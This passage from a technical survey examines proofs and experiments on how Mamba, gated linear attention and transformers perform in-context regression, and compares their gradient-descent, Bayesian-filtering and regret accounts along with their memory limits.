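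The assumptions about tokens are more fragile. GRIL's windows line up with the examples only if the prompt strictly alternates inputs and answers and starts in the right place. With one stray token at the front, the first window would hold that token, an input and its answer. Every later window would hold an answer, the next input and its answer, and the layer would never write a correct product. Ordinary text has no such fixed pattern. When Sushma and colleagues train GRIL as a language model, they move the window one token at a time, and their best version adds a decay that depends on the input, but the proof covers neither choice.

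Both constructions use hand-set weights, so they establish only the first of the four claims, that the architecture can represent the algorithm. A trained network could compute the same function with quite different weights. In the gated network, for instance, multiplying a row of one gate matrix by a constant and dividing the matching row of the other by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. Training may also fail to reach that function. Zucchet and colleagues report that gradient descent does not find the one-layer LSTM solution, and Sushma and colleagues found that GRILs with windows of four or five tokens failed to match one gradient step after training, even though they could have ignored the extra tokens.

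## What training provably finds in one-layer Mamba and gated linear attention

Jiang and colleagues prove that training a simplified Mamba layer finds a gradient-step solution. They start from random weights, train by gradient descent on in-context linear regression, and show that the layer learns to add multiples of $y_t x_t$ to a slowly decaying state. The theorem is sound evidence about training, but the term "online gradient descent" in the paper's title describes the result poorly.

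### From random weights to a discounted average

The prompts are standard. Each has $N$ noise-free examples with $d$-dimensional Gaussian inputs, one $(x_i, y_i)$ pair per token, and a query $(x_q, 0)$. The model is a single layer of the selective recurrence, without the convolution or output gate. Its prediction is the output of the channel that carries $y$.

Jiang and colleagues train only part of the layer. They fix $A = -I$, so every coordinate of the state decays at the same rate, and freeze the step size at $\Delta = (\ln 2)/N$ by setting $w_\Delta$, the vector that would make it depend on the token, to zero. They train $W_B$ and $W_C$, whose entries start as independent standard Gaussians, and two bias vectors, which start at zero and stay there. The proof requires a state size of about $d^2$ or more per channel, a small learning rate, and a prompt length of at least order $d$. Gradient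 descent runs on the exact expected loss, as if the training data were unlimited.

Let $B$ and $C$ be the parts of $W_B$ and $W_C$ that act on $x$, and $b$ the column of $W_B$ that acts on $y$. With $\alpha = e^{-\Delta} = 2^{-1/N}$, the prediction is

$$\hat y_q = (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha^{N-i+1}\, y_i\; x_q^\top \big( C^\top B\, x_i + y_i\, C^\top b \big).$$

The prediction therefore depends on $C^\top B$ and $C^\top b$. Since the average of $y_i x_i$ is $w$, the best choice for $C^\top B$ is a multiple of the identity. The term with $y_i^2$ gives no useful information about the direction of $w$, so $C^\top b$ should be zero.

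Gradient descent could stall before reaching the target, because the gradient is also zero when some diagonal entries of $C^\top B$ are zero. A layer stuck there would never use those input coordinates. Starting from random $B$ and $C$ with a wide state avoids this. If the state has $d_h$ coordinates, each column of $B$ and $C$ starts with a squared length near $d_h$, while the inner product of two different columns is only about $\sqrt{d_h}$. The squared lengths set how fast each diagonal entry moves towards its target, and the inner products disturb that movement. Each entry has about $d$ such disturbances, so their combined effect stays small when $d_h$ is well above $d^2$. Jiang and colleagues show by induction over training steps that the gap to the target then shrinks exponentially.

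Write $\tilde h_t = C^\top h_t$ for the part of the state that a query can read. In the limit of training,

$$\tilde h_t = \alpha\, \tilde h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\, y_t x_t, \qquad \hat y_q = \alpha\, x_q^\top \tilde h_N, \qquad \beta = \frac{2(1+\alpha)}{\alpha\,(3(1-\alpha)d + 4 - 2\alpha)} .$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale, and it is close to 2 for long prompts. With $N = 50$ and $d = 4$, $\alpha$ is 0.986 and $\beta$ is 1.84, which gives these weights:

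| Example | Decay by the time of the prediction | Weight on $y_i x_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 0.500 | 0.0126 |
| 25 | 0.697 | 0.0176 |
| 50 (newest) | 0.986 | 0.0249 |

The oldest example has 0.507 times the weight of the newest. In general the ratio is $2^{-(N-1)/N}$, which is 0.59 for a prompt of four examples and approaches one half as the prompt gets longer. The best linear attention layer would give every example the same weight, $1/(N+d+1)$, which is 0.0182 here.

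The theorem bounds the loss, defined as half the mean squared error, by $3d(d+1)/(2N)$. This bound is loose. A model that always answers zero has a loss of $d/2$, so the bound guarantees something better only when $N$ exceeds $3(d+1)$. The appendix also has an exact formula, which simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d(d+1)}{2\,(n + d + 1)}, \qquad n = \frac{1+\alpha}{3(1-\alpha)} \approx 0.96\,N .$$

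For $d = 4$ and $N = 30$, the exact loss is 0.295, while the bound gives 1.0. Setting $n = N$ gives the loss of the best linear attention layer, so the discount raises the loss only slightly. In ten dimensions, the loss with 10 examples is 2.667 for Mamba and 2.619 for linear attention, and with 70 examples it is 0.702 for Mamba and 0.679 for linear attention.

Simulations agree with the theory. Jiang and colleagues trained a layer with $d = 4$ and 80 state coordinates on 3,000 prompts of 50 examples. $C^\top B$ became close to diagonal, $C^\top b$ became close to zero, and $\tilde h_t$ turned towards $w$ as the layer read more examples. For prompt lengths from 4 to 80, the measured losses followed the exact formula. The width condition seems to matter more for the proof than for the result, since a state of only 8 coordinates reached a loss of 0.293, close to the predicted 0.295.

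### Comparison with true online gradient descent

The limiting update can also be written as

$$\tilde h_t = \tilde h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,(\beta\, y_t x_t - \tilde h_{t-1}) .$$

This is a gradient step of size $1-\alpha$ on $\tfrac12 \|\tilde h - \beta\, y_t x_t\|^2$, which moves the state towards a scaled product of the current example's input and label. Online gradient descent on the regression task would instead add a multiple of $(y_t - \tilde h_{t-1}^\top x_t)\,x_t$. In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues more cautiously write "a variant of" online gradient descent, but the variant leaves out the residual $y_t - \tilde h_{t-1}^\top x_t$, which corrects prediction errors.

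On noise-free Gaussian data, true online gradient descent with a step size of $1/(d+2)$ reduces the expected squared distance to $w$ by the same fraction with each example. For $d = 4$, its loss after 50 examples is about 0.0002, while the trained Mamba layer's loss is 0.188, more than 800 times as high. Since the simulated losses match the formula for a discounted average, the layer can't be correcting its errors to any useful extent.

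They also differ on prompts longer than those in training. Once online gradient descent has found $w$, further examples change nothing. The discounted average, by contrast, drifts towards $\beta w$, and its scale is right only because the prompt ends about halfway there. If the layer from the table received 100 examples, with $\Delta$ unchanged, its average prediction would be 1.36 times the right answer and its loss would rise to 0.47. (A linear attention layer that adds up examples without dividing by their number would do worse still, at 1.67.)

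The trained layer computes one discounted batch step, the case described earlier for Mamba's matrix form. The discount isn't learned either. If $\Delta$ were $c/N$, the oldest example would have about $e^{-c}$ times the weight of the newest, so setting $c = \ln 2$ gives it half the weight. On this task the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ approaches zero, where the layer becomes linear attention. This frozen discount is the only difference between Mamba and transformers in Jiang and colleagues' theorem, though they conclude that the two learn in context by different mechanisms.

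They do offer some support for freezing $w_\Delta$. When they trained it from a random start, its norm fell from 0.89 to 0.18 over 80 epochs, although it had nearly levelled off by then. This suggests that the step size doesn't need to depend much on the token for this task. We can't infer from this what decay rate the layer would learn, because the bias $b_\Delta$ sets that rate.

The theorem's main contribution is to show that training aligns separate, randomly initialized key and query matrices with each other and removes their dependence on $y$. Many proofs for transformers instead merge the two matrices into one or start them from special values. The result establishes the third of the four claims, a match in the weights, for this reduced layer and a discounted batch step.

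### Gates as weights on examples

When all examples come from one task, a gate has little to do. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, study prompts that mix several tasks, so that some examples deserve more weight than others. Their model is gated linear attention, $S_t = G_t \odot S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, where the gate $G_t$ depends on the token. If all entries of $G_t$ equal a single number $g_t$, one layer can compute

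$$\hat y_q = x_q^\top P \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad \omega_i = g_{i+1}\, g_{i+2} \cdots g_{N+1},$$

where token $N+1$ is the query. This is the discounted gradient step described earlier, with a preconditioning matrix $P$ added, and the paper calls it weighted preconditioned gradient descent. Each gate scales only what came before it. If all gates lie between 0 and 1, the weights can therefore never decrease from one example to the next.

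Li and colleagues also prove that $L$ layers can carry out $L$ such steps. Unlike a single layer, a stack can correct prediction errors, because each layer subtracts its prediction from the $y$ slot of every token. The slot then holds the remaining error, and the next layer writes that error times $x_i$.

The steps still differ from ordinary batch gradient descent, because a recurrent layer at token $i$ can use only examples up to $i$. Each token's error is computed from its own partial estimate of $w$. The table below shows the effect for the earlier prompt with hidden weights $(2, 1)$, assuming open gates and a step size of $1/3$.

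| Example | Answer | Error under the shared estimate (5/3, 4/3) | Error under the token's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

As shown earlier, a second batch step of the same size moves the prediction for the query $(1, 2)$ from 4.33 to 4.22. If the query token doesn't write to the state, a second recurrent layer instead moves the prediction to 5.22, further from the right answer of 4, because the layer uses errors computed at early tokens that later examples have already corrected. Training could lead to a smaller second step, but that wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Li and colleagues compare the problem to online gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks. If the query token does write to the state, it adds another term that multiplies the previous estimate by $1 - x_q^\top P x_q$.

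### What the gates should learn from mixed tasks

Suppose each example has its own weight vector $w_i$. Let $R$ hold the correlations between the examples' tasks, and let $r$ hold each task's correlation with the query's task. For standard Gaussian inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best $P$ is the identity and the best weights are

$$\omega^\ast = \big(R + (d + \sigma^2 + 1)\, I\big)^{-1} r ,$$

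up to a factor that can move between $P$ and $\omega$. The formula favours examples related to the query and discounts those that repeat one another. If all examples share the query's task, every weight is $1/(N+d+\sigma^2+1)$. The gates should then stay open, so on Jiang and colleagues' task the ideal gated layer is plain linear attention.

The formulas of Li and colleagues give the mean squared errors below for 20 noise-free examples with $d = 4$, ten from the query's task and ten from an unrelated one. Always answering zero would give an error of 4.

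| Order of examples | Linear attention | One gate for the whole state | Separate gates for rows of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task first | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Related task first | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

When the unrelated task comes first, a gate can close at the boundary between the tasks and erase the state. When the related task comes first, a single gate doesn't help, because it can't reduce the weight of later examples without reducing the weight of earlier ones at least as much. Separate gates solve this by keeping two copies of the running sum. One copy keeps every example and the other erases the first task at the boundary, so subtracting the second copy from the first leaves only the related examples.

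This requires the gate to know where the boundary is. Gates that respond to the random values of $x$ and $y$ produce weights that fluctuate from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues therefore add marker coordinates to the tokens and put a special delimiter token after each task. In their experiments, layers trained without delimiters did strictly worse. With delimiters, trained layers reached the predicted optimum whenever the more relevant task came later. When it came earlier, single-gate layers missed the optimum and layers with separate gates reached it. (The text describes the single-gate loss in that case as lower than the optimum, which must be a slip, because restricting the weights can't improve the best loss.)

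Li and colleagues also prove that the best $P$ and $\omega$ are unique, apart from scale, under the condition

$$(s_{\max} - s_{\min})\,(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}) \;<\; \sigma^2 + \sum_i s_i + s_{\min} ,$$

where the $s_i$ are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions and the $\lambda_i$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $R$. With equal variances the left side is zero and the optimum is always unique. The paper calls the conditions mild, but they are easy to break otherwise. Consider noise-free inputs with variances 1, 1, 1 and 4, and a prompt with 10 examples of one task and 15 of an independent one. The eigenvalues are 10 and 15, so the left side is 15 and the right side only 8. The optimum could still be unique in this case, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

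A more basic limit is that these theorems only describe the loss landscape. They identify the best weights within a family whose key, query and value matrices already separate $x$ from $y$, but they don't prove that gradient descent finds those weights. Jiang and colleagues prove that training produces this separation, but they keep the decay fixed. Neither paper proves that a layer learns its keys and gates together.

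### Learning to skip outliers

A third theorem covers training both, but for classification. In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group, study prompts in which some examples have misleading labels. They also set $A = -I$, but they train $w_\Delta$. Because $\Delta_t$ is the softplus of $z_t = w_\Delta^\top u_t$, the decay factor is $1 - \sigma(z_t)$ and the write coefficient is $\sigma(z_t)$. A very negative $z_t$ brings $\Delta_t$ close to zero, so the layer skips the token. Mamba's gate can therefore remove the current example, which the gate in *Gating is Weighting* can't do.

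Each input is a relevant pattern plus a random amount of an irrelevant one, and all patterns are orthogonal. A task picks two relevant patterns and labels one $+1$ and the other $-1$. An outlier has an extra pattern added to its input and, in training, a random label. The weight of example $i$ at the query is

$$\sigma(z_i) \prod_{j=i+1}^{q} \big(1 - \sigma(z_j)\big),$$

and it multiplies the label and the match between key and query, as in a weighted gradient step.

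Li and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent trains the Mamba layer to match examples with the query's pattern and to give outliers weights near zero. This works on new tasks, and on new outliers if they contain a combination of the training outliers whose coefficients have a positive sum. For the same layer without the gate, which is linear attention, the guarantee holds only when fewer than half of the examples are outliers, because with more than half, wrong labels can outweigh right ones. Mamba's guarantee extends to any fraction below 1, but only if the test prompt contains fewer outliers than a typical training prompt did. A fraction near 1 therefore requires test prompts shorter than the training prompts. Mamba also trains more slowly than linear attention, by a factor of about the number of examples in a prompt.

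In simulations with 20 examples per prompt and 60% outliers in training, Mamba's error stayed below 1% with nearly 80% outliers in the test, which the theorem doesn't cover. Linear attention failed when more than 50% were outliers. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the outliers were reviews with the words "James Bond" inserted. With 75% outliers, a three-layer Mamba scored 74.1% when the outliers were far from the query and 72.0% when they were close, while linear attention scored 70.2% and 69.8%. Mamba's gain on real text is thus modest, and it shrinks when the clean examples are far from the query.

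This sensitivity to position arises because the gate learns to roughly halve a clean example's weight with each clean example between it and the query, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' layer the weight halves once over the entire prompt. If the weights halve at every example, the weighted average is about as good as a plain average over three examples, however long the prompt. That is enough for classification with orthogonal patterns, but in four-dimensional regression it would give a loss of 1.25, compared with 2 for always answering zero.

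Li and colleagues compare sufficient conditions for the two models, so a model may work without a condition that its proof uses. The theorem also covers only single-head linear attention, so it doesn't show that Mamba resists outliers better than softmax transformers do.

### Gates that transform the labels

Content-dependent gates can also let a layer handle tasks other than linear regression. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) considers tasks of the form $y = g(\theta^\top x)$ plus noise, where $g$ is a polynomial that all tasks share. The direction $\theta$ changes with each prompt but always lies in the same unknown set of $r$ coordinates out of $d$.

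A plain gradient step can fail completely here, for example when $g(z) = z^3 - 3z$ and $z = \theta^\top x$ is standard Gaussian. The average of $y x$ is then $\theta$ times the average of $z^4 - 3z^2$, which is $3 - 3 = 0$. More examples don't help, because linear attention has no signal to add up. The average of $y^3 x$, however, is $324\,\theta$, so a layer that cubes the labels first could find the direction of $\theta$.

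Mamba's gate can do something close to this. If the step size depends on the label, each write is proportional to $y_t\,\sigma(y_t/\rho + b)$ instead of $y_t$, where $\rho$ and $b$ are constants. Expanding the sigmoid gives terms in $y_t^2$, $y_t^3$ and so on, some of which correlate with the direction. The layer still sums products of labels and inputs, but it transforms the labels in a way that no gradient step on the original squared error would. The prediction no longer changes in proportion to a change in one label, so changing a label and measuring the prediction could distinguish this layer from one that takes such a gradient step.

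Oh and colleagues prove that the model then needs about $r^3$ examples at test time, or $r^6$ if $g$ is an even function, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number doesn't depend on $d$ or the degree of $g$. Earlier bounds for linear transformers grow with the degree, while those for softmax transformers resemble Mamba's. Softmax attention also transforms the labels, so this ability isn't specific to recurrence.

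The theorem shows less about training than it may appear to. The researchers fix the gate by hand, with a strongly negative $b$ that makes forgetting negligible. They merge the key and query matrices into one diagonal matrix and train it with a single gradient step, then fit a small feedforward network to its output. The inputs already include all products of two coordinates. The theorem also requires training prompts with more than $d^8$ examples, which is over a trillion for $d = 32$.

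The experiments used standard models, with $d = 32$, $r = 8$ and training prompts of 64 examples. A 12-layer Mamba and a 6-layer transformer both predicted better than kernel regression on the relevant coordinates alone. With training prompts of 16 examples, the transformer got much worse and Mamba hardly changed. This fits the idea that Mamba learns the direction within the prompt, but these deep models could use another method, and the experiments don't isolate the gate's effect.

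### Bayesian filtering as an alternative

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, reject the gradient-descent account altogether. In their view, a trained selective SSM keeps an estimate of a hidden state and updates it by Bayes' rule. Their tasks are linear dynamical systems with Gaussian noise. The parameters change from task to task, and the model has to predict the next observation from the previous ones. If the parameters are known, the optimal method is the Kalman filter:

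$$\hat z_t = A \hat z_{t-1} + K_t\,(x_t - C A\, \hat z_{t-1}),$$

where $A$ now describes how the hidden state $z_t$ evolves, $C$ how observations depend on it, and the gain $K_t$ how much to trust each new observation.

Zhang and Xing's main theorem is that training leads to the optimal Bayesian prediction as the context grows, assuming that training reaches a global optimum and that the networks computing the coefficients are expressive enough. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, because the function that minimises expected squared error is always the Bayesian posterior mean. The same argument would apply to a sufficiently expressive transformer.

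The representation proof also has gaps. It gives the transition matrix as $A - K_t C$, but expanding the filter equation gives $(I - K_t C)A$. In one dimension, with $A = 0.9$, $C = 1$ and a gain of 0.5, the first expression equals 0.4 and the second 0.45. The construction also needs a step counter to look up the changing gain, but the model's gates depend only on the current input. A filter with a constant gain would not need the counter.

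A second theorem states that Bayesian filtering outperforms gradient descent when the noise is correlated over time. However, the gradient descent predictor in this comparison is very weak, because it predicts the next observation with a slightly shrunken average of all past observations, ignoring their order. The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent that fits a linear map from each observation to the next, which a linear attention layer can implement once neighbouring observations share a token.

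In the experiments, a one-layer selective SSM came close to the optimal error on synthetic systems with four hidden dimensions, while linear attention levelled off at a higher error. On artificial text with slowly changing hidden topics, Mamba stayed accurate beyond 200 characters of context, whereas a transformer's accuracy peaked and then fell. Selective recurrences seem well suited to tracking a changing state. However, these results compare only the models' predictions, and several internal algorithms could produce the same predictions.

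Regression allows a more direct test, because there the hidden state is just the constant vector $w$. The Kalman filter then becomes

$$\hat w_t = \hat w_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - \hat w_{t-1}^\top x_t),$$

which is online gradient descent with a matrix in place of the step size. On this task, then, the Bayesian account predicts more error correction than the gradient-descent account. On noise-free data the filter finds $w$ exactly after $d$ examples. Jiang and colleagues' trained layer, with $d = 4$, still has a loss of 0.188 after 50.

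## Proved differences between attention and state-space models in in-context regression

The theorems so far each concern one kind of layer, and most measure error only on the final prediction. Arda and colleagues give attention and SSMs the same regression task, measure the error on every prediction, and prove how much error each family cannot avoid. The two differ little on plain regression, since the best single layer of either kind takes a weighted gradient step. The large differences mostly concern memory, and they appear when a model must first find the right input among earlier ones.

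### Regret and its three sources

The examples arrive as a stream of $T$ steps, and the model predicts each answer $y_{t+1}$ from everything before it. The hidden weights $w$ are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_w$, and each answer has added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The benchmark is the Bayes predictor, which knows these distributions and returns the expected value of $y_{t+1}$ given the history. No predictor has a lower expected squared error. The cumulative regret of a predictor $g$ is its total excess error over this benchmark:

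$$\text{Reg}_T(g) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[(g_t - g_t^{\text{Bayes}})^2\big].$$

The average avoidable error per prediction tends to zero if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but does not shrink if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Arda and colleagues also let an answer depend on an earlier input. Write $\rho(s)$ for the position of the input that produced $y_s$. The Bayes prediction is then

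$$g_t^{\text{Bayes}} = x_{\rho(t+1)}^\top \Big(\sigma^2 \Sigma_w^{-1} + \sum_{s \le t} x_{\rho(s)} x_{\rho(s)}^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{s \le t} y_s\, x_{\rho(s)} .$$

To compute this, a model has to pair each answer with its input, average the products with suitable weights, and look up the past input that the next question refers to. In standard in-context regression, the token already contains the pair and the query, so the model only has to do the averaging.

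### Even and exponential weights

A single layer of linear attention, or a single SSM layer with fixed decay, can weight an example only by its lag, meaning how many steps ago it arrived:

$$g_t = x_{t+1}^\top \sum_{u \ge 0} \kappa_u\, y_{t-u}\, x_{t-u} .$$

This is the weighted gradient step from earlier sections, with each $\kappa_u$ a matrix that can also precondition the step. Arda and colleagues prove that, for long streams, no other term such a layer could add would improve its prediction. The best linear attention layer gives equal weight to the last $L$ examples and none to older ones, while the best SSM layer uses weights that decay exponentially.

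Their formulas give the following regrets for one-dimensional inputs when the inputs, hidden weight and noise all have variance 1.

| Predictor | Regret after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 9,990 |
| Equal weights on all examples | 2,493 |
| Equal weights on the last 300 examples | 188 |
| Exponential weights that halve every 120 examples | 162 |
| Sum over all examples, divided by their number so far | 20 |

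Using every example does so badly, even though $w$ never changes, because the weight per example is fixed in advance while the number of examples grows. The best fixed weight for the full stream is about $3/(2T)$. With this weight, the estimate of $w$ is on average only 15% of its proper size after 1,000 examples and 150% at the end. A window of 300 reaches the right scale after 300 examples and stays there, but its estimate is noisier.

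The exponential weights work better than the window because they put more weight on each recent example (0.0058 against 0.0033), so the estimate grows to its proper size sooner, while older examples still reduce the noise. Arda and colleagues prove that any weights that depend only on lag have a minimum regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. The SSM attains this minimum to leading order. Linear attention's regret is at least $2/\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.15) times the minimum, even with the best window. This factor is larger when $w$ varies more in some directions than in others, because the SSM can use a different decay for each direction, while attention has one window for all of them. With variances of 1 and 4 in two directions and unit noise, the factor is 1.19.

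This doesn't contradict Mahankali and colleagues' proof that weighting examples evenly is optimal for linear attention. They scored only the last prediction, where the number of examples is always the same. Under that scoring, decay can only worsen the prediction, as it did slightly in Jiang and colleagues' trained layer. So the SSM's modest advantage here comes from the scoring rule.

The difference also disappears if the layer can divide by the number of examples so far. Both families then have regret that grows only like $\log T$, with the same leading constant. Sushma and colleagues' construction includes this division as the factor $\eta/t$, and softmax attention does something similar when it normalises its weights.

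A second layer can reduce the regret further, to a constant. For standard Gaussian inputs, with $a_t$ the average of $y_s x_s$ and $U_t$ the average of $x_s x_s^\top$, the predictor is

$$g_t = x_{t+1}^\top (2I - U_t)\, a_t .$$

This is exactly two steps of gradient descent, though Arda and colleagues describe it as adapting to the inputs that happened to arrive. The first step from zero reaches $a_t$, and the second adds $a_t - U_t a_t$. Both architectures can represent it, attention by changing the query and the SSM by changing the estimate. The constant can be large, however. In the one-dimensional example, two steps beat one from the ninth example on, yet the total regret is about 84 instead of 20, because the first prediction alone contributes 66. The one-step total would reach the two-step total only after nearly $10^{18}$ examples.

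### The weights that trained models use

These theorems describe the best possible layers, which training might not find. Arda and colleagues trained the two simplified layers from random starting weights, on two-dimensional regression with streams of 4,096 steps. They then fitted a weighted sum of the products $y_s x_s$ to each layer's predictions on new prompts. For the best of five runs in each family, the fit explained 99.92% of the variation in the predictions. The fitted weights were nearly flat for attention and decayed exponentially for the SSM, within about 15% of the predicted values.

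This is good evidence for the gradient-descent account because it recovers the weight on each example and matches the predictions. The SSM also learned its decay, which Jiang and colleagues had frozen. But both layers use only products, with no activation functions, and a full Mamba block has more ways to depart from a gradient step.

A further test compared two standard components, one layer of a LLaMA-style transformer with softmax attention and one layer of Mamba-2. In a task simpler than regression, each model received 128 noisy observations of a number and had to estimate the number after each one. In one version the number stayed fixed, so the best estimate weights all observations equally. In the other it drifted, and the best estimate is 0.9 times the previous estimate plus 0.1 times the new observation. The table gives the squared distance between each model's estimate and the Bayes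 estimate, as a percentage of the Bayes estimate's mean square.

| Number to estimate | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (even weights are best) | 0.32% | 0.61% | Mamba-2 has 1.9 times the regret |
| Drifting (exponential weights are best) | 8.0% | 1.9% | Transformer has 4.3 times the regret |

The researchers then retrained each model from starting weights that favoured the other family's pattern. This cut Mamba-2's error on the fixed number by 60%, to below that of the ordinary transformer. It cut the transformer's error on the drifting number by 70%. Both architectures can therefore represent both patterns, and the original gaps reflect what they learn easily in 450 training updates. In a follow-up with two runs, the transformer learned the exponential pattern from an ordinary start after 1,800 updates.

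Arda and colleagues take this as support for their theory of lag-only weights. A simpler explanation is that each task has an exact solution that suits one of the models. Arda and colleagues put a zero token before the observations, so softmax attention with equal scores gives exactly the right average for the fixed number. A recurrence with a constant decay of 0.9 solves the task with the drifting number. The tasks have no inputs $x$, so they also can't show whether either model multiplies inputs by answers. They only test how the models average over time, which is one part of a gradient step.

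### Pairing an answer with an earlier input

If each answer arrives $K$ steps after its input, a one-layer SSM with fixed decay needs a convolution of width $K+1$ to form the products $y_s x_{s-K}$ that a gradient step requires.

When each answer $y_s$ arrives $K$ steps after its input $x_{s-K}$, one layer of linear attention cannot do in-context regression at any width or context length, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The layer compares the current token with a past token and returns a value from that same past token. Because $y_s$ and $x_{s-K}$ sit in two different past tokens, the layer can pair the input with the newest answer but not with older ones. Two layers are enough, because the first can copy the token from $K$ steps back and the second can do the regression.

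The SSM then needs less memory than attention. Its convolution must store the last $K$ tokens, and its state stores a running estimate whose size doesn't depend on $T$. Attention with a fixed number of layers needs a window that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ to match the SSM's rate of regret. This applies to softmax attention too, and extra width doesn't help. The window must grow because a prediction from $D$ layers with a window of $L$ depends on at most $1 + D(L-1)$ tokens, and the error of an estimate from $n$ noisy examples shrinks only like $1/n$.

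The comparison assumes that attention stores every token in its window, but linear attention can avoid this in its recurrent form. A second layer that keeps one running sum and divides it by the number of examples would not need growing memory. The advantage therefore comes from keeping running sums instead of storing tokens, and linear attention can share it.

To test this with standard models, Arda and colleagues used a contextual bandit task. Each step offers one of 30 options and a number that affects the option's chance of giving a reward. The model predicts whether the current option will give a reward, but the rewards arrive 16 steps late. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a predictor that ignores the history, and 1 means it matches the Bayes predictor.

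One-layer transformers scored below 0.01. A two-layer transformer with an attention width of 16 scored near zero with a window of 16 tokens, 0.20 with 17 and 0.895 with 256. Mamba-2 also scored near zero with a convolution of width 16 and improved at 17. Beyond that width, its score depended mainly on the size of its state. Among the models that scored at least 0.8, the smallest transformer stored 25,697 numbers, including learned parameters, and the smallest Mamba-2 stored 4,909, a ratio of 5.2. Counting only what each model stores about the prompt, the ratio is about 15 (16,384 numbers against 1,072). On a simpler bandit task, the ratio of the totals was 2.2.

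The researchers set the starting weights of both models to favour a lag of 16 and reported the best of many runs. The scores therefore show what the architectures can do with help, and ordinary training could easily do worse. The threshold at 17 doesn't necessarily apply to deeper SSMs. In a smaller test with a lag of 4, two simplified SSM layers scored 0.95 or more with convolutions of width 3, although few training runs succeeded.

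### Looking up an input by its content

In the last version of the task, position no longer identifies the right input. Each input comes with one of $R$ keys, and every key appears once in each cycle of $R$ steps, in random order. An answer that arrives with a given key belongs to the input that came with the same key in the previous cycle. With three keys, the order might be b, a, c in one cycle and a, c, b in the next. The model needs to match keys both to pair inputs with answers and to find the input for the next prediction.

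Pairing tolerates some confusion between keys, because the product of an answer and the wrong input has mean zero and averages out over many examples. Lookup errors don't average out, since each prediction depends on one particular past input. A linear attention layer can therefore have a nearly correct estimate of $w$ and still predict badly, because it applies the estimate to a blend of past inputs. This is a memory failure and isn't evidence against the gradient-descent account.

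The keys in this task are vectors with only about $\log R$ coordinates, so they overlap slightly. Arda and colleagues prove the following for a large number of keys and a fixed number of layers.

| Architecture | Width or state needed to avoid regret proportional to $T$ |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | About $\log R$ is enough |
| SSM with sigmoid gates in its first layer | At least about $R/\log R$, and a multiple of $R$ is enough |
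| Linear attention | No width is enough |
| SSM with fixed decay, or with gates that are linear in the token | No width is enough |

As a function of the next key, the output of a $D$-layer linear attention model is a polynomial of degree at most $3^D$. A polynomial of fixed degree in about $\log R$ variables has far fewer than $R$ coefficients, so it can't return $R$ unrelated answers. The same argument covers SSMs with linear gates, with degree $4^D$. Softmax attention avoids this limit because its exponentials can turn a small difference between two keys into a nearly all-or-nothing choice. A sigmoid gate can also make sharp choices, but the SSM has to keep each candidate in its own part of the state until it is needed.

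The gap in width between $\log R$ and $R$ is exponential, but softmax attention also stores all $R$ candidates, one token at a time, because its window must reach back up to $2R - 1$ steps. The lower bound for the SSM allows sigmoid gates only in the first layer. Mamba has selection in every layer, and Arda and colleagues could not extend their proof to that case.

### Earlier bounds on copying and recall

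Older results support a similar conclusion by counting bits. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that reads a string of $L$ random tokens and then has to repeat it. A recurrent model retains the string only through its state, so a model with $|S|$ possible states can produce at most $|S|$ different copies. An alphabet of $A$ tokens gives $A^L$ strings, so the chance of an error is at least $1 - |S|/A^L$. To keep this chance small, the number of bits in the state must grow in proportion to $L$. A two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its width by finding the previous occurrence of the last few tokens and repeating the token that followed, but the number of tokens it stores still grows with the string.

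Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that recurrent models whose memory grows more slowly than the context cannot reliably retrieve information from the context, even if they can write out intermediate steps before answering.

Bounds of this kind often still allow a model to store many tokens. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Their experiments suggest that learning limits models more than state capacity does. Models of about 160 million parameters could learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, but Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on test strings only slightly longer, which limited state capacity can't explain.

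Arda and colleagues' bound instead counts the numbers in the state and allows each unlimited precision. A bound in bits does not constrain such a state, since a single real number could in principle encode the whole prompt. Neither kind of bound limits standard in-context regression, where the prompt supplies the query and a single gradient step needs only the $d$ numbers in the sum of $y_i x_i$.

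### Lookup in trained models

Arda and colleagues tested lookup with a 10-option version of the bandit, using two-layer models and 32 keys in 11 dimensions. The softmax transformer reached a score of 0.8 in 9 of 35 combinations of width and window, and the same transformer without softmax reached it in none. Full Mamba-2 reached 0.8 in 8 of 24 combinations, while an ablated version with a fixed decay and no activation functions on its writes did not reach it in any.

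The failures are consistent with the theory, but it doesn't predict them at this size. For two layers of linear attention and 11-dimensional keys, the bound allows the model to distinguish up to 167,960 keys, but the task had only 32. The theorem also doesn't cover feedforward layers, which the transformer without softmax kept. The experiments are therefore separate evidence that lookup is hard without some sharp nonlinearity.

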